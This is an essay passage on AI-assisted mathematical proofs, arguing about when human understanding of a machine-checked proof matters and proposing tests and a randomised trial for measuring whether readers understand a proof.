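Explanations are harder to check than proofs. Lean can confirm that each step of a proof is valid, but it can't check whether an explanation picks out the steps that matter or gives readers an accurate understanding. A fluent but misleading explanation could leave people thinking they understand a proof when they don't. This is a reason to test AI explanations, but not to reject them, since people write misleading explanations too.

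Another reply is that people use many results without understanding them. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked. Mathematicians often cite theorems whose proofs they have never read. They also proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Those results no longer depend on an unproved assumption, even though nobody can yet explain the proof of the hypothesis.

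Users still need to understand what a theorem means. After the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, a computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. But Aaronson explained that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist. It doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, Shor's method for factoring numbers. Certifying the proof didn't prevent this mistake. Answering Buzzard's first question requires the same kind of understanding, because someone has to judge whether a formal statement means what people think it means.

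The strongest reply is that people need to understand a proof only if human understanding is the goal. This seems right, so whether they need to understand it depends on the problem. If a hospital wants a faster method for scheduling operations, a checked method that nobody understands may be all it needs. Navier–Stokes, as Tao describes it, is close to the opposite case because the solution had little direct practical use.

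Much research has both aims. People who fund mathematics may hope for understanding now and applications decades later. In the past they didn't have to choose, because the applications came from the understanding. If AI can find the applications directly, they will have to decide how much to pay for understanding alone. Some mathematicians are fairly relaxed about this. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, finds the profession's reactions on blogs such as Tao's generally positive, although everyone accepts that daily work will change.

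### Measuring understanding

If understanding is the goal, people need a way to tell whether they have reached it. Asking readers isn't enough. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and readers may be no better at judging their own understanding. A tester could instead ask a reader, without AI help, to:

- explain the main ideas from memory to another specialist, as Buckmaster did by phone
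- find an error that the tester has put into the argument, and repair it
- say which conclusions would survive if one of the assumptions changed
- give a shorter or simpler proof
- use the method to prove something new.

The condition about AI help matters most for the last two. Sernau's team and Claude cut the Riemann proof by more than 99% in under a week, which shows that a proof can get much shorter without most people understanding it any better. Alpöge expects the method to extend to an even more general version of the hypothesis. If number theorists prove that version without AI help, it will be excellent evidence that they understand the method, whereas a proof by Claude would mostly be evidence of what Claude can do.

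Extending a result is probably the best single test of understanding, because it is hard to do by memorising. People substantially improved May's unit distance result within weeks, so at least a few had clearly understood the idea. But the test can be unfair, because a method may solve one problem perfectly and have no further uses, leaving even someone who understands it completely with nothing to extend.

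A trial could compare ways of explaining a proof. One group of graduate students might get the Lean code and an AI tutor, while another might get a paper by human experts. After a month, both groups would answer the same questions without AI, and graders who didn't know which group each student was in would mark the answers.

The main obstacle is finding enough students. With 20 in each group, the trial would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it were large, about 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 63 in each group, and few specialised fields have 126 suitable students. Testers could use easier proofs that more students can follow, but the results might not apply to a proof as long as the Riemann one.

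An AI could take the same tests. If it explained a proof well, corrected errors in the proof and extended it, we could hardly deny that the AI understood the proof in the sense these tests measure. The tests therefore don't identify a problem that only people can solve.
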